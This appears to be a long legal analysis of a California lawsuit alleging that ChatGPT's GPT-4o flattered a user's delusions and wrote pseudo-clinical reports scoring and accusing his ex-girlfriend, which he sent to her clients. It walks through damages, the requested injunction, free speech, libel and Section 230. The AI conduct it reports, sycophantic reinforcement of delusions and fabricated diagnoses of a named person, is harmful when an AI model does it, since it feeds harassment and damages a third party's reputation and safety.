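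Doe alleges "significant and ongoing damage to her business", along with lost professional relationships and opportunities. Her lawyers do not identify a lost client, a canceled contract or a sum. Because the user allegedly sent the reports to her clients and managers, a real loss is quite plausible, and one client who left after reading a report would probably be enough. Money she spent protecting herself might count too.

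Doe does not need to have been OpenAI's customer to bring the unfair competition claim. In *Law Offices of Mathew Higbee v. Expungement Assistance Services* (2013), an appeals court let a lawyer sue a company that he accused of practicing law without a license and taking business from him, although he had never dealt with the company. The case is a useful precedent for a claim about unlicensed psychology. But Higbee competed with the company for the same clients, whereas Doe says she lost business because of what one of OpenAI's customers did with its product.

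Even a successful UCL claim would bring Doe no damages. In *Korea Supply Co. v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that a private plaintiff can recover only restitution, meaning money that the defendant took from the plaintiff or that already belonged to the plaintiff. A broker in that case had expected a commission of more than $30 million on a military radar sale and blamed a competitor's bribery for losing it. The broker had never owned the commission, so could not recover it under the UCL. Doe's lost income is similar, since it never went to OpenAI. The only relevant payments to OpenAI were subscription fees from the man she accuses of stalking her, and restitution of those would go to him.

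The remaining remedy is an injunction. A judge rather than a jury decides UCL claims, so Doe's jury demand will not help her here. But under *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), one injured person can seek an order that mainly protects the public without bringing a class action. Her negligence and product claims could also support an injunction, though a judge would be more likely to limit it to protecting Doe herself. If the UCL claim fails, she will find it much harder to justify changing ChatGPT for everyone.

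### Compensation and the user's share of the blame

Doe's compensation would have to come from the other five claims. She asks for damages, interest and costs, but does not name a total. She also asks to collect "jointly and severally" from all five defendants, but California's limits on this could cost her most of an award.

Under Civil Code section 1431.2, which voters approved in 1986, a defendant can be responsible for all of a plaintiff's economic losses but only for its own share of noneconomic losses. These include emotional distress and injury to reputation, which make up most of the harm Doe describes. A jury can assign a share of fault to someone who acted intentionally and is not a party to the case. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man attacked outside a bar sued the bar for poor security. The jury assigned 75 percent of the fault to the attacker, 20 percent to the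 bar and 5 percent to the victim.

Suppose, for example, that a jury values Doe's distress and damaged reputation at $2 million and her lost income at $100,000, and assigns 75 percent of the fault to the user and 25 percent to OpenAI. OpenAI would owe a quarter of the $2 million, or $500,000, plus all of the lost income, for a total of $600,000. Doe could try to collect the other $1.5 million only from the user, whom she has not sued. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to emphasize how badly the user behaved, even if it loses every argument about duty.

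### Punitive damages for a decision by safety staff

Civil Code section 3294 allows punitive damages when a plaintiff proves "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence, as Counsel Stack's *California § 3294* sets out. This is a higher standard than the one for compensation, where Doe needs to show only that her version is more likely true than not. The statute defines the three terms:

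- *Malice* is conduct intended to injure the plaintiff, or despicable conduct carried out in willful and conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety.
- *Oppression* is despicable conduct that subjects someone to cruel and unjust hardship in conscious disregard of their rights.
- *Fraud* is deliberately deceiving someone, or concealing an important fact, in order to injure them or deprive them of property or legal rights.

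Doe doesn't accuse OpenAI of wanting to hurt her, so her request for punitive damages depends on conscious disregard. Edelson PC uses that phrase under all five claims for damages and calls OpenAI's conduct "willful" and "wanton", but never "despicable". OpenAI could ask the judge to strike the request because that word is missing, although Doe could probably correct the wording. It would be harder for her to prove what OpenAI's staff were thinking.

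If the reviewer took the August weapons flag for a false alarm and missed the reports about Doe by reading too quickly, that was careless but not malicious. Doe needs evidence that someone saw the danger to her and restored the account anyway. Likewise, a November report that sat unread in a queue would suggest poor management, while a note showing that an employee had checked the account, found the reports about Doe and left the account open would be much more damaging to OpenAI.

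Even that note might not be enough, because of who wrote it. LegalFina's *Section § 3294* explains that a company owes punitive damages for an employee's malicious act only if an "officer, director, or managing agent" committed the wrong, authorized it, approved it afterward, or knowingly kept on an unfit employee. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined managing agents as employees with substantial authority over decisions that ultimately determine company policy, and found that a zone manager who ran eight stores qualified.

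The reviewer who reopened the user's account and the support agent who answered Doe probably would not qualify, because they handled individual cases rather than setting policy. The head of the safety team might qualify if that person wrote the rules for appeals. Doe could therefore ask who decided how many people would review bans, what they had to read and what happened to reports from victims. If a senior manager knew that victims' reports were going unanswered and chose not to fix it, that would be a policy decision. She could also try to prove that an executive learned of the reinstatement and approved it, but Justia's *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages* cites a ruling that such approval also requires clear and convincing evidence.

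A judge may be reluctant to decide this before discovery. Plaintiffs defending a request for punitive damages argued before the Santa Barbara County Superior Court (2026) that whether someone is a managing agent is generally a question of fact. If the San Francisco judge agrees, Doe could use discovery to find out who made these decisions.

The design theory avoids the problem of rank, since Sam Altman is an officer and Doe alleges that he personally rushed GPT-4o's release. The Decoder reports that Altman had warned about sycophantic AI years earlier. It also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI executives admitted internally that they had not brought GPT-4o's harmful effects under control. If the internal records confirm the admission, and it came before or during the user's months of conversations, it could be the best evidence of conscious disregard in the case. An admission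 made only around the model's retirement in February 2026 would be much weaker evidence, because the user was in custody by then.

#### How large an award could be

The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court overturned a $145 million punitive award to a couple who had received $1 million in compensation. It said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and that when compensation is substantial, an equal amount may be the limit. The California Supreme Court applied these limits in *Simon v. San Paolo U.S. Holding Co.* (2005), cutting a $1.7 million punitive award to $50,000 because the plaintiff's compensation was only $5,000.

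The figures below are invented. The $600,000 comes from the example above, and the calculation assumes that the court compares the award with what OpenAI itself owes.

| Compensation OpenAI owes | Punitive damages at 1 to 1 | Punitive damages at 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $450,000 |
| $600,000 | $600,000 | $5.4 million |

A court would choose between these ratios mainly by how reprehensible the conduct was. It would weigh heavily against OpenAI if someone senior there had knowingly ignored a stalking victim's plea. OpenAI's wealth could not justify an award that was otherwise too large. The jury would hear about the company's finances only after finding malice, oppression or fraud and awarding compensation. The jury also could not punish OpenAI for harm to other people, which matters because Doe's lawyers represent other families who blame ChatGPT and may want to tell the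 jury about them.

Even $5.4 million would be a small cost for a company of OpenAI's size. The injunction could cost it much more.

### The nine changes to ChatGPT

Edelson PC asks for nine orders. Four concern what ChatGPT writes, one concerns disclosure, three concern how OpenAI deals with dangerous users, and the last would put the company under outside supervision. A court can punish a company that disobeys an injunction, so each order has to be clear enough for OpenAI to know what it must do.

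| What OpenAI would have to do | Could a court define it? | Could a court supervise it? |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT's answers** | | |
| (a) Stop providing unlicensed psychology or therapy | Only by first deciding what section 2903 covers | With difficulty, since it depends on private conversations |
| (b) Stop clinical-style analyses of identifiable people | Yes, if limited to diagnosing or scoring private individuals | Largely, with test prompts |
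| (c) Prevent ChatGPT from reinforcing delusions or targeting people | Not as written | Only by measuring how often it fails |
| (d) Prevent it from presenting a user's claims as an expert evaluation | Yes, as a required statement in each report | Largely, with test prompts |
| **Disclosure** | | |
| (e) Disclose the risks of dependency, delusion and misuse | Yes, if the order includes the wording | Easily |
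| **Dangerous users** | | |
| (f) Intervene when users show "dangerous or escalating behavior" | Only with a clearer threshold | With difficulty, one account at a time |
| (g) Promptly review credible reports of stalking and threats | Yes, with a deadline | Yes, from response times |
| (h) Keep safety flags and document the reasons for reversing them | Yes | Yes, from OpenAI's records |
| **Supervision** | | |
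| (i) Accept independent monitoring and audits | Yes, if the order sets the monitor's powers | Yes, through the monitor's reports |

The request about delusions is the least workable. A model cannot reliably tell a delusion from an unusual belief that is true, and no known training method would stop every mistake. ChatGPT still failed in some cases after the improvement that OpenAI reported in October 2025, and each such failure would violate the order. A judge could instead require regular testing and publication of the results, which would be easier to enforce, though Doe would get much less from it.

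The ban on clinical-style analyses is more precise and closer to Doe's injury, but OpenAI will object that any order controlling what ChatGPT may write restricts speech. The requests about abuse reports and safety flags largely avoid that objection because they concern the company's own procedures. They also address the two decisions at the center of the case. Doe's lawyers word the safety-flag request in two ways. The version in the body of the complaint would require OpenAI to "preserve and act on" earlier flags, which could force it to keep wrongly banned people locked out. The version in the final list of requests is much better because it would let OpenAI reverse mistaken flags after "documented review and justification".

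A judge could also decline to order the changes Doe seeks. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a UCL suit over staffing levels in nursing homes because a state agency was better equipped to monitor them. OpenAI can make the same argument about therapy by chatbot. Licensing boards can ask a court to stop violations of their laws if the director of the state's Department of Consumer Affairs approves (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). The Board of Psychology is part of that department. The argument is weaker against the requests about reports and flags, because no licensing board oversees how OpenAI responds to stalking victims.

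OpenAI will probably also argue that the danger has passed because it has retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and courts do not issue injunctions against conduct that has clearly ended. That argument could defeat an order aimed at GPT-4o's design. It is weak against the requests about bans and reports, which apply whatever model people use.

The injunction also matters for legal fees, because each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own. Doe asks for hers under Code of Civil Procedure section 1021.5, which lets courts award fees to plaintiffs whose suits enforce an important right and significantly benefit the public. An order requiring OpenAI to investigate every credible stalking report could qualify, though a verdict that only awarded Doe money probably would not.

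### The ban she does not request

The complaint does not ask the court to ban the user permanently from ChatGPT, even though a permanent ban was the main thing Doe wanted when she wrote to OpenAI in November 2025. In the emergency application filed the day after the complaint, Edelson PC said that OpenAI's records would help show that his account "must be permanently shut down". The complaint's closest request, on intervening with dangerous users, would leave OpenAI to decide whether he was one of them. The temporary block that a judge ordered in April did not depend on the complaint's list of requests.

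Doe may still be able to get the ban. Her list ends by asking for any other relief the court considers just, and she could amend the complaint to name the ban. But a judge might hesitate to rely on that general phrase to ban a man who is not a party to the case.

The nine requests also don't include warning the people whom OpenAI's records identify as targets, although Edelson PC says near the start of the complaint that Doe is suing partly to make OpenAI do this. The requests would require OpenAI to review credible reports internally and disclose general risks to the public, but not to tell a particular woman that a user has been writing about her.

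## The objections: no physical injury, free speech, and a libel claim that was not made

Four days after Doe sued, the law professor Eugene Volokh assessed her claims on The Volokh Conspiracy, the legal blog he founded. He was skeptical of most of them because Doe describes emotional distress rather than physical injury, and because making a company pay for the effects of words may violate the First Amendment. He added that a claim for libel, meaning written defamation, might overcome both problems, but Doe had not made one.

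### Emotional distress without physical injury

Volokh wrote that courts usually allow negligence claims for pure emotional distress only in a narrow range of cases. California also limits these claims, but its Supreme Court dropped the requirement of bodily harm in *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980). A doctor had wrongly told a woman that she had syphilis and advised her to tell her husband. She suspected him of an affair, and the marriage broke down. The court let the husband sue for his distress, although he was not the patient, because harm to him was foreseeable and the doctor's advice also concerned him.

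*Molien* resembles Doe's case in that a false clinical finding hurt someone who had not asked for it. But in *Burgess v. Superior Court* (1992), the court limited *Molien*'s reasoning about duty to the facts of that case and held that foreseeable distress does not create a duty by itself. It let a mother whose baby suffered brain damage during delivery sue her obstetrician for her own distress because she was also his patient. A plaintiff must now show a duty that the defendant took on, that the law imposes, or that arises from a relationship between them.

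*Potter v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co.* (1993) is a bigger obstacle for Doe. Toxic waste that Firestone sent to a landfill contaminated the wells of people living nearby, who feared they would get cancer. The court held that nobody has a general duty to avoid carelessly causing emotional distress. A plaintiff can recover for such distress only if the defendant took responsibility for her emotional condition or breached some other duty to her. With rare exceptions, the breach of that other duty must also have threatened physical injury.

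Doe could argue that OpenAI took on a responsibility to protect her state of mind when a support agent told her that the company was carefully reviewing her report. This argument is weak because the agent promised only a review.

She could also rely on losses that are not emotional, since Edelson PC alleges damage to her reputation and business. But California also restricts negligence claims for purely financial loss. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove residents away. The usual claim for a damaged reputation is defamation, and a judge may ask why Doe should recover for that damage without meeting defamation's requirements.

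The threats are her best answer to *Potter*. If OpenAI breached a duty to protect her from the user, that breach arguably threatened physical injury, even though he never attacked her. However, the threats have the weakest connection to ChatGPT. The reports have the strongest connection, but they threatened her reputation, not her physical safety. To recover for distress under *Potter*, she may have to prove that the chats and the reports made him more dangerous, which again depends on the chat logs.

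The product claims have a similar problem, though Volokh acknowledged exceptions. One is *Kately v. Wilkinson* (1983), in which a California appeals court let people in a ski boat sue for emotional distress after the boat struck and killed a friend in the water, allegedly because of a steering defect. That exception would be hard to extend to Doe because *Kately* involved a death.

A claim for reckless infliction of emotional distress would require outrageous conduct but not physical danger. Doe does not make that claim either. Judge Conway dismissed a similar one in *Garcia*, the Florida case about a boy's suicide. According to the law professor Eric Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), she did not find the chatbot company's conduct outrageous and said that any such conduct was directed at the boy, not at his mother, who was suing. OpenAI could likewise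 argue that its conduct was not directed at Doe, who never used ChatGPT to talk about any of this, although the reports were about her and OpenAI had her email from November.

### Negligence claims over films, songs and games

For the free speech objection, Volokh quotes a legal brief about people who sued over harm that a film, song or game had allegedly inspired. Two of the cases come from California appeals courts. In *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981), minors sexually attacked a nine-year-old girl on a San Francisco beach, allegedly copying a scene from the television film *Born Innocent*. The court held that the girl had to show more than negligence. She had to show incitement, meaning that NBC intended to cause imminent lawless action and that the film was likely to cause it. Her lawyer had conceded that he could not show this. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the court applied the same rule to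 a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's "Suicide Solution".

*James v. Meow Media* (2002) followed a 1997 school shooting in Kentucky, in which a 14-year-old killed three students. The victims' parents sued companies behind video games, a film and websites that he had used. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit, mainly because the shooting was not foreseeable enough to create a duty under Kentucky law. It added that liability would raise serious First Amendment problems. The victims in *James* and *Olivia N.* were strangers to the companies, so Doe cannot distinguish these cases on the ground that she was not the user.

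The brief gives two reasons for the rule. Companies would censor themselves if they had to pay whenever someone reacted badly to a work, and negligence is a vague standard for speech because a jury decides only afterward whether the speaker should have taken more precautions. The second reason applies equally to Doe's design claim, since a jury applying the risk-benefit test makes much the same judgment.

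But her case differs from these in important ways. NBC broadcast one film to millions of people and knew nothing about the children who copied it. ChatGPT wrote about a named woman for a single man, and by mid-November OpenAI had her complaint about him. A scored report about a failed relationship is also a private matter. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the US Supreme Court protected people who had picketed a soldier's funeral, largely because their signs addressed public issues, and it said that speech on purely private matters often gets less protection.

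These differences help Doe most with the reports and much less with the flattery about sleep apnea, which concerned medicine and did not mention her. If a doctor had published a book praising the same theory, and a reader had become obsessed and harassed his ex-girlfriend, she would almost certainly lose a negligence suit against the doctor. Doe needs to explain why a chatbot that praises the theory to one person should be treated differently. Her best argument is probably that GPT-4o allegedly adapted to the user's delusions for months, which a book cannot do.

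### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The media cases matter only if the First Amendment covers what ChatGPT writes. Volokh believes it does and cites *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, an article he wrote with Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson. They argue mainly that people have an interest in using AI to read and write what they choose, without laws that unduly restrict what it can produce. They do not claim that software has rights.

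Barthold (2026) extends this argument in *AI + 1A*, written for the think tank TechFreedom. He argues that AI companies also express themselves when they choose training data, set alignment objectives and design guardrails. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about social media companies' editorial choices. EFF, a digital rights group, also warns that if chatbots had no protection, a government could ban those that criticize it.

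The users' interests are a strong argument against parts of the injunction Doe seeks. Volokh considers the injunction a particularly clear problem because its restrictions are so broad. A woman preparing to ask a court for protection from her stalker may want ChatGPT's help describing his behavior. If OpenAI had to prevent all clinical-style analyses of identifiable people, it might block her too. California courts can issue narrower orders. In *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007), the state's Supreme Court held that a judge could bar a woman from repeating statements about a restaurant after a trial had established that they were defamatory. Doe could seek a similar order covering specific statements about her, but she would have to prove libel before a court could grant it.

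The argument is less convincing as a defense to damages. Goldman, who strongly supports free speech protection for chatbots, wrote that he was "extremely uncomfortable" celebrating a listener's rights when the listener was allegedly addicted to the material and used it to harm himself. Defending those rights is equally awkward when a chatbot feeds the listener's delusions. But the rule would also apply to everyone else who uses ChatGPT, most of whom have good reasons to want frank or unusual answers.

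#### The *Garcia* ruling

In *Garcia*, Character Technologies raised a free speech defense that OpenAI could also raise here. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, the company argued that courts had consistently dismissed negligence and product claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led to suicide or homicide. It also argued that the mother's suit threatened its users' right to receive the chatbot's words.

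In May 2025, Judge Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, the Free Speech Center reports. But she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The company had compared chatbots to video games and other protected media. According to Courthouse News, Conway replied that the decision depended on "how Character A.I. is similar to the other mediums", and that the company had not explained this.

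Critics quickly attacked the ruling. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free speech group FIRE, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory". Goldman thinks words strung together are obviously speech. In his view, the only real question is who is speaking, and Character Technologies obscured it by emphasizing its users' right to listen and saying little about its own role as a publisher. He suggests that the company did this so it could still argue in other suits, such as those for defamation, that it was not a publisher.

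OpenAI faces the same choice. It could claim GPT-4o's agreeable manner as its own editorial expression, but it would then find it harder to argue that the user was the real author of the reports about Doe. Relying only on users' rights would avoid that problem, but OpenAI would have to defend this particular user's interest in what ChatGPT told him.

*Garcia* gives Doe limited help because Conway left the First Amendment question open and the case settled before she answered it. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) notes this and concludes that many chatbot outputs are protected. The question has since come up in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where a victim's widow argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The National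 Law Review expects the ChatGPT cases consolidated in California's courts to raise it too. A ruling in those cases would matter more to Doe than *Garcia* because it would come from her own state's courts.

### Account decisions as conduct

Doe can avoid part of the dispute by relying on what OpenAI's employees did. Edelson PC says the "human decisions" to restore the user's account and to leave it open after her report made the design defects worse. Neither decision required an opinion from ChatGPT. Giving a dangerous customer access to a service is not obviously speech, even if the service produces text.

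OpenAI will answer that the harm still came from words. If the user had asked ChatGPT only for recipes that autumn, reinstating him would not have hurt Doe. Her negligence claim therefore depends on what ChatGPT wrote for him, and a court could treat the claim as indirectly punishing speech. A duty to ban users for what they write would also affect their speech rights.

This answer is more convincing for some decisions than for others. On August 29, OpenAI had to judge whether writing that its system had linked to weapons was dangerous. If it had to pay for every wrong guess, it would probably ban many innocent people who write about chemistry, war or illness. On November 13, it had a woman's report that a named man was using ChatGPT to harass her. Investigating that report would have placed little burden on anyone else's speech. A judge could order OpenAI to answer such reports within a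 set time without controlling what ChatGPT may write.

The design of GPT-4o is harder to classify. Conway tried to separate defects in the app from ideas and expression within it. Goldman calls that distinction "illusory", because nobody can discuss a defect in an app without discussing what the app does. He overstates this, since a judge can assess an abuse-reporting form without reading any conversations. But his criticism applies well to sycophancy, because a jury cannot decide whether GPT-4o was too agreeable without deciding what it should have said to the user.

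### What a libel claim would offer Doe

A libel claim would answer both of Volokh's objections. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the US Supreme Court allowed states to compensate private people for negligent defamation and counted "personal humiliation, and mental anguish and suffering" among the injuries. Doe would not have to show physical danger or prove that OpenAI meant to incite anyone. The First Amendment limits defamation suits but does not forbid them. As AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* says, defamation "is not protected speech", though a court may still have to decide who the speaker was and whether that person was at fault.

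Doe would first have to show publication, which in defamation law means communicating the statement to someone other than the person it describes. Volokh notes that one recipient can be enough, so ChatGPT's delivery of a report to the user might qualify by itself. OpenAI might also be liable for the user's forwarding of the report, because the originator of a defamatory statement is responsible for repetition it should reasonably have foreseen. Doe has good evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen the forwarding. One report ended with an offer to prepare a version "for distribution", and by November 13 Doe had told OpenAI that the user was distributing the reports. Edelson PC alleges that the harassment reached people in several states and countries.

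Libel also requires a false statement of fact. An insult or a harsh opinion is not enough, but in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) the US Supreme Court held that calling something an opinion does not protect it if it implies a fact that can be proved false. The reports contain both kinds of material:

| Statement about Doe | Could a court treat it as fact? |
|---|---|
| She "lied during [a] critical mission question" | Probably, if the context identifies the question |
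| "[Z]ero instances of admitting personal contribution to rupture" | Probably, since readers could compare it with her messages |
| She engaged in "covert psychological abuse" | Less certain; from an ex-boyfriend it may sound like opinion, but in a clinical report it resembles a finding |
| "Final Score: 26% (D- equivalent)" | Not as a grade, but it implies that a real method produced it |

The clinical style therefore matters. A client who receives an angry email from Doe's ex-boyfriend will know that it is one side of a quarrel, but the same accusations may look like test results in a report described as using "reproducible psychoanalytic scoring". OpenAI would reply that nobody could take a report with a "D-" for character seriously, and some recipients may have agreed. Doe would need to show how they understood it.

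Finally, Doe would have to prove fault. Public figures must show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses one activist's unusual attempt to meet that standard in a suit against Google. Doe is a private person, so she should need to prove only negligence to recover compensation for actual harm. She could argue that OpenAI was careless to let ChatGPT issue what looked like diagnoses after hearing only one side. For the period after her email, she could add that OpenAI knew of the problem. But the email gave few examples of false statements, and the user could keep sending reports he had already saved.

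### What courts have decided about defamation by AI

OpenAI won the first American libel case over a chatbot's output to reach a decision on the merits, *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as an accused embezzler. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI before trial on May 19, 2025, on several independent grounds, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that represented the company. One was that the journalist could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact, because he had seen several disclaimers, knew that ChatGPT had invented things before, and had received answers saying that it could not do what he asked.

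Plaintiffs have since done better against Google, at least in the early stages. On July 24, 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a suit over answers from Google's Bard chatbot that falsely accused him of sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Judge Meghan Adams found ordinary defamation law sufficient for that stage, though she called the dispute "a new frontier".

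In September, a federal judge in Illinois let James Keene, a former FBI informant, pursue a claim over three of four AI summaries in Google's search results. One of them described him as serving life in prison for murdering three women. Google relied on *Walters*, according to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), but the judge found the cases "wholly distinct". Search engine users expect facts, the judge reasoned, whereas the journalist in *Walters* asked a chatbot to generate work for him and ignored many signs that it was unreliable.

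A Munich court went further and temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers. The court treated the AI summaries as Google's own content, according to technology writer Glyn Moody's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). Germany's constitution protects free expression less strongly than the First Amendment does, so the decision is of little use in the San Francisco case.

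These decisions support the idea that a company can defame someone through AI, and they weaken the suggestion that a chatbot's words are not speech at all. *The Listener's First Amendment* points out that a court applying the actual-malice standard has in effect accepted that the output can defame. But the Illinois ruling is not entirely good for Doe, because the judge considered asking a chatbot to generate work very different from running a search, and her ex-boyfriend, like the journalist in *Walters*, asked it to generate work.

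### Whether it matters that the user asked for the reports

Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* reports that OpenAI described ChatGPT in that case as "a private drafting tool" that helps people write content they own. On that view, ChatGPT's answer to the journalist was no more a publication than a letter typed in a word processor. The argument fits Doe's case better, because her ex-boyfriend apparently wanted a document that blamed her and gave ChatGPT his version of events, while the journalist in *Walters* wanted an accurate summary and did not supply the false accusation.

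The result should depend on who contributed each statement. If the user wrote that Doe had lied and asked ChatGPT to correct his spelling, OpenAI did little more than a word processor would. If he described an argument and ChatGPT concluded that she had committed "covert psychological abuse", the accusation came at least partly from ChatGPT. A human ghostwriter who invented such a finding would not be excused from liability by the client's request for something nasty. Without the prompts, nobody can tell which description fits most of the reports. Volokh cautions that much depends on the details of the statements.

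Doe's case also differs from *Walters* in whether the user believed ChatGPT. The journalist in *Walters* did not, but Doe's ex-boyfriend apparently believed it completely and called one conversation about her "AI scientific research". However, he already blamed Doe, so a report that agreed with him may not have lowered his opinion of her much. Her larger losses came from the people he sent it to, and for those she would need the rule on foreseeable repetition. The exhibits include printouts of ChatGPT pages, and if he sent people links to such pages, she might not need that rule, because OpenAI's own servers would have delivered the reports to them.

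OpenAI might also mention that Doe gave him a prompt for a clinical analysis in July 2025. A person who invites a defamatory statement about herself generally cannot sue over it. But her prompt asked about his mental state, so she did not invite an assessment of hers.

### Why the claim may be missing, and whether Doe can still add it

Doe does not appear to have added a libel claim since Volokh suggested one in April 2026. In late May, Edelson PC described the case as the first "AI-facilitated stalking case". The firm's complaint calls the reports "defamatory" several times but does not explain why its six claims do not include defamation.

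One plausible reason Doe did not sue for libel is that the claim would fit badly with her product claims. She would have to present ChatGPT's output as statements that OpenAI published. But to win the product claims, she wants the court to see ChatGPT as a badly designed product, not a source of ideas like the mushroom encyclopedia in *Winter*. California lets plaintiffs plead inconsistent theories as alternatives, but OpenAI would quote one theory to rebut the other.

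Doe may also have left out a libel claim because of California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets defendants ask a judge to strike claims that arise from speech on a public issue. Such a motion normally halts discovery, which Doe needs, and a plaintiff who loses it has to pay the defendant's legal fees. OpenAI could try this against her existing claims too, but a libel claim would be an obvious target. Doe would have a good reply, because in *FilmOn.com v. DoubleVerify* (2019) the California Supreme Court refused to apply the law to confidential reports that a company had sold to its clients, on the grounds that they did not contribute to public debate. Reports about an ex-girlfriend, written for one paying subscriber, have even less to do with public debate.

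A libel claim added later could also be too late, because California allows only one year to sue. In her November 2025 email, Doe complained of seven months of abuse, so most of the reports probably date from April 2025 or later, within a year of the day she sued. By December 2026, a new claim over most of them would be late unless the court treated it as part of the original suit. California courts do so when the new claim rests on the same general facts, injury and cause of harm. Doe's claim would probably meet that test, since the complaint already quotes the reports and describes the damage to her reputation.

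### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, is the main reason people rarely win suits against websites over what other people post. It says an online service is not the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". A content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so the same text can have more than one provider.

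Law professor Ryan Calo argues that this protection does not cover ChatGPT's answers because OpenAI is their publisher, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations*. He was discussing wrongful death cases, but the reasoning applies to Doe's. If ChatGPT composed the phrase "covert psychological abuse", OpenAI was at least partly responsible for creating it and was not just hosting something the user had posted.

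OpenAI's best response would draw on *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). A federal appeals court held that a roommate-matching site lost its protection for questions about sex, sexual orientation and children that it required people to answer, but kept it for whatever they chose to write in an open comments box. OpenAI could compare ChatGPT to the comments box, since people can type anything into it. But the box only displayed what people wrote, whereas ChatGPT allegedly added scores, categories and conclusions. The exhibits carry a banner about user-generated content, but OpenAI cannot become a mere host by labeling its model's work as the user's.

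The defense is stronger for the Base64 message and for any report in which ChatGPT only polished accusations the user had written. If ChatGPT converted his sentence into Base64 without changing its meaning, he provided the information and the software only reformatted it.

Account decisions raise a separate issue, since websites have successfully used Section 230 to defend their failure to remove abusive users. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), a man's ex-boyfriend impersonated him on a dating app and sent many strangers to his home and workplace. The man complained repeatedly, then sued over the app's design and its failure to stop the abuse. A federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of those claims because they depended on profiles that the ex-boyfriend had created. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court had held that a complaint from the victim does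 not end Section 230 protection.

*Herrick* is a difficult case for Doe because it closely resembles her November claim. But the abuser in *Herrick* wrote the Grindr profiles, while ChatGPT allegedly wrote the reports. If the user was the reports' real author, OpenAI could argue that Doe is blaming it for failing to remove someone else's content. If ChatGPT was at least a co-author, Section 230 should not protect OpenAI's decision to let it keep writing. A separate provision of Section 230 protects companies that restrict objectionable material in good faith. That would help OpenAI if the user had sued over his August 28 ban, but it does not cover the decision to reverse the ban a day later.

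The failure-to-warn claims have some independent support. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman alleged that a modeling website knew two men were using it to find victims to drug and rape, but did not warn its members. A federal appeals court in California held that Section 230 did not bar her claim, because the company could have warned her without removing or changing users' posts. OpenAI could similarly have warned someone its own records identified as a target, though this Doe already knew that her ex-boyfriend was stalking her.

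## The emergency order of April 13, 2026 and the rights of the absent user

Judge Harold Kahn made the first reported ruling in the case four days after Doe sued. He ordered OpenAI to keep the user's accounts suspended until a hearing on May 6 and to give Doe's lawyers copies of his chat logs by April 17, Bloomberg Government reported. The order was addressed to OpenAI, but it kept the user off ChatGPT and required OpenAI to hand over his conversations even though he was not in court.

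### What Doe asked for and what she got

On the morning of April 9, Doe's lawyers at Edelson PC told OpenAI's lawyers that they would seek an emergency order. Later that day, OpenAI offered to suspend the user's accounts "pending a full review" and to take some steps to stop him from opening new ones. Doe's lawyers thought the offer inadequate and applied the next day for a five-part order.

| Doe's request | What OpenAI had offered | What Kahn ordered |
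|---|---|---|
| Deny the user access to ChatGPT and all other OpenAI products | Suspension during its review | Accounts stay suspended until May 6 |
| Make sure he has not opened new accounts | Unspecified steps | No ruling reported |
| Tell Doe if he tries to use ChatGPT | Nothing | No ruling reported |
| Warn the police and other potential victims if OpenAI has reason to think he is a threat | Nothing | No ruling reported |
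| Preserve his chat logs and account records and give them to Doe | Nothing reported | Chat logs to Doe's lawyers by April 17 |

OpenAI had already suspended the accounts, so Kahn's order mainly barred it from restoring them for 23 days. That still helped Doe, because OpenAI had banned the same man in August and let him back in a day later. But a suspension is easy to evade if it doesn't cover new accounts. In its Tumbler Ridge suits, Edelson PC alleges that the shooter opened a second account after OpenAI closed the first.

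The request to warn other people rested on thin evidence. Doe's lawyers stated as fact that the user's chat logs "named specific targets", but they had not seen the logs and wanted them partly to find out who was in danger. They also asked that OpenAI act if it had "any reason to believe" he was a threat, a vague standard for an order that a court can punish someone for violating. Kahn may have thought it simpler to give the logs to Doe's lawyers, who could call the police themselves.

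Doe also requested expedited discovery, which would give her evidence earlier than the usual schedule. She wanted the chat logs, OpenAI's internal messages about the August flag and the reinstatement, and its records on her November report. Bloomberg Government mentions only the chat logs. Her lawyers could therefore have received everything the user typed without learning why OpenAI lifted the ban.

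### The sliding-scale test

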